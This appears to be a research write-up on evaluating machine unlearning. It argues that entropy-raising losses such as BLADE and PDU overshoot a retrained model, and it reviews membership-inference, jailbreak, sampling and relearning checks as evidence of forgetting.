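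These results are for a ResNet-18 after unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The attack compares the model's probability for the correct label with the average from four models trained without the forget set.

| Model | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, test set | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.595 |
| Retrained | 94.3% | 93.8% | 0.502 |
| ReGUn | 96.7% | 90.6% | 0.510 |

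ReGUn came close to the retrained model on the attack but lost about three percentage points of test accuracy. Averaged over four measures, including accuracy on retained images, it was the closest of the ten methods to retraining when the forget set was 1% or 50% of the data, and second closest at 10%.

However, all forget images in a batch share one target, which averages predictions across images and so tends to be flatter than a model's prediction for a single unseen image. With equal numbers of images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average is close to uniform even if the model is nearly certain about each image.

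A model that fully fitted such targets couldn't classify 96.7% of the forget set correctly. Training on retained images presumably counteracts the flattening, so the good match with retraining depends on the balance between the two losses. Mirlach and colleagues report accuracy and attack scores in their main results, but not entropy, so it is uncertain whether ReGUn also reproduces the retrained model's entropy.

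The study also doesn't cover text. For a language model, averaging next-token distributions over different questions would mix unrelated names and dates, so each forgotten question would probably need its own set of similar unseen questions.

### Natural ignorance is far from uniform

Xu and colleagues measured an entropy of about 4 nats at the tokens carrying invented facts, so maximum entropy is a poor imitation of a model that hasn't learned the facts. The table below converts three entropy levels into the equivalent number of equally likely tokens. The last column assumes that the correct token is one of them.

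| Distribution at the answer token | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of options | Chance that 128 samples include the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 3.96 | 52 | 92% |
| BLADE's cap, 128,000 tokens | 8.23 | 3,760 | 3.3% |
| Uniform, 128,000 tokens | 11.76 | 128,000 | 0.1% |

A model that never saw the data can still make many lucky guesses. Making an unlearned model's output distribution uniform prevents them, which a developer may want for a password or a home address. But the model then behaves differently from one that never saw the data, and this can expose the forget set through the Streisand effect.

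The excess is even larger at tokens that don't carry the fact. A retrained model would still predict "is" or "born in" easily, but the losses of Yuan and colleagues and of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues raise entropy at every position in the forget set's answers. PALU avoids most of this by leaving ordinary words alone.

Published results also show this overshoot. For Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's 1% split, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report an average probability of 0.002 for the forgotten answers after BLADE, compared with 0.166 for the retrained model. Their overall score rises as this probability falls, so BLADE scores 0.808 and retraining 0.655. PDU also has a higher forget success score than retraining. As with the attack scores after random relabelling, scoring above the retrained model is a sign of excessive forgetting.

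After unlearning with BLADE, a model sometimes answers forget-set questions with strings of meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that this is safer than a plausible wrong answer, and suggest replacing such output with "I don't know". That could work well for users, but it would turn a flat distribution into a peaked one without changing what the model has forgotten.

PALU also goes further than retraining in membership inference tests. Zhai and colleagues report the results as AUROCs, where a value above 0.5 means that the forget set looks more like training data than held-out examples do. For Llama 3.1 8B, a loss-based attack scored 0.36 on the retrained model and 0.14 on the PALU model. An attacker who reversed the rule and looked for unusually high loss would score 0.64 on the retrained model and 0.86 on the PALU model. Yet PALU had the best forget quality of all the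 methods tested, with a p-value of 0.92. The forget quality test compares how strongly the models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, so it can miss a large difference in the absolute probability of the answers.

### What to check after training on entropy

When an unlearning method's loss raises entropy on the forget set, high entropy there mostly shows that the optimisation worked. It isn't independent evidence of forgetting, because the model was trained to produce it.

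A model can also reach the target entropy while keeping the information. Suppose the logits for four possible answers are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the first answer is correct. If unlearning divides all four by 100, the entropy is within 0.0002 nats of the maximum. But the order hasn't changed, so greedy decoding still gives the correct answer, and anyone with access to the logits can multiply them by 100 to recover the original distribution.

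Something like this may have happened with PDU. In tests by Zhai and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the loss-based attack had an AUROC of 0.44 on PDU's model, close to the 0.36 on the retrained one. Another attack, Min-K%++, had an AUROC of 0.91 on PDU's model and 0.49 on the retrained one. Min-K%++ measures how many standard deviations a token's log probability is above or below the average for that position. Shrinking all the logits hardly affects this score once the distribution is nearly flat, so the attack can detect that a model still slightly favours the original token. The result shows that a flat output can retain a clear trace of training, though it doesn't prove that the facts are recoverable.

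Several other checks are still informative:

- **Questions left out of unlearning.** Researchers can train on half of the questions about an author and measure entropy on the other half. A rise on the second half suggests that the effect extends beyond the trained wording, although it could also mean that the model has learned to flatten its output whenever the author's name appears.
- **Rephrased and adversarial prompts.** In tests of BLADE on Llama 3.2 1B, two jailbreak prompts recovered a substantial part of the answer for only 2% to 3% of forget-set questions. This is stronger evidence than entropy on the original questions.
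- **Repeated sampling.** Leak@k can reveal answers that greedy decoding misses, provided that a retrained model supplies the baseline for lucky guesses.
- **Relearning.** Researchers can fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on the forget set and see how quickly the answers return. One pass cut the overall unlearning score by 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU.

The relearning figures need a control, because a model that never saw the forget set would also learn some of it from one pass. Relearning would be evidence of hidden knowledge only if it were faster than in a retrained model. Entesari and colleagues warn that pushing forgetting too far can make the data easier to relearn. PDU goes well past the retrained model's score, but they didn't test whether it has this effect.

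Entropy is more useful as evidence when the unlearning method didn't train it directly. Suppose a method changes only the probability of the original answers, and entropy at the fact-carrying tokens then rises to about the retrained model's level. That match is informative because the loss didn't directly target entropy. Similarly, if a method trains entropy only on the forget set, researchers can still use entropy on the retain set to look for damage elsewhere.
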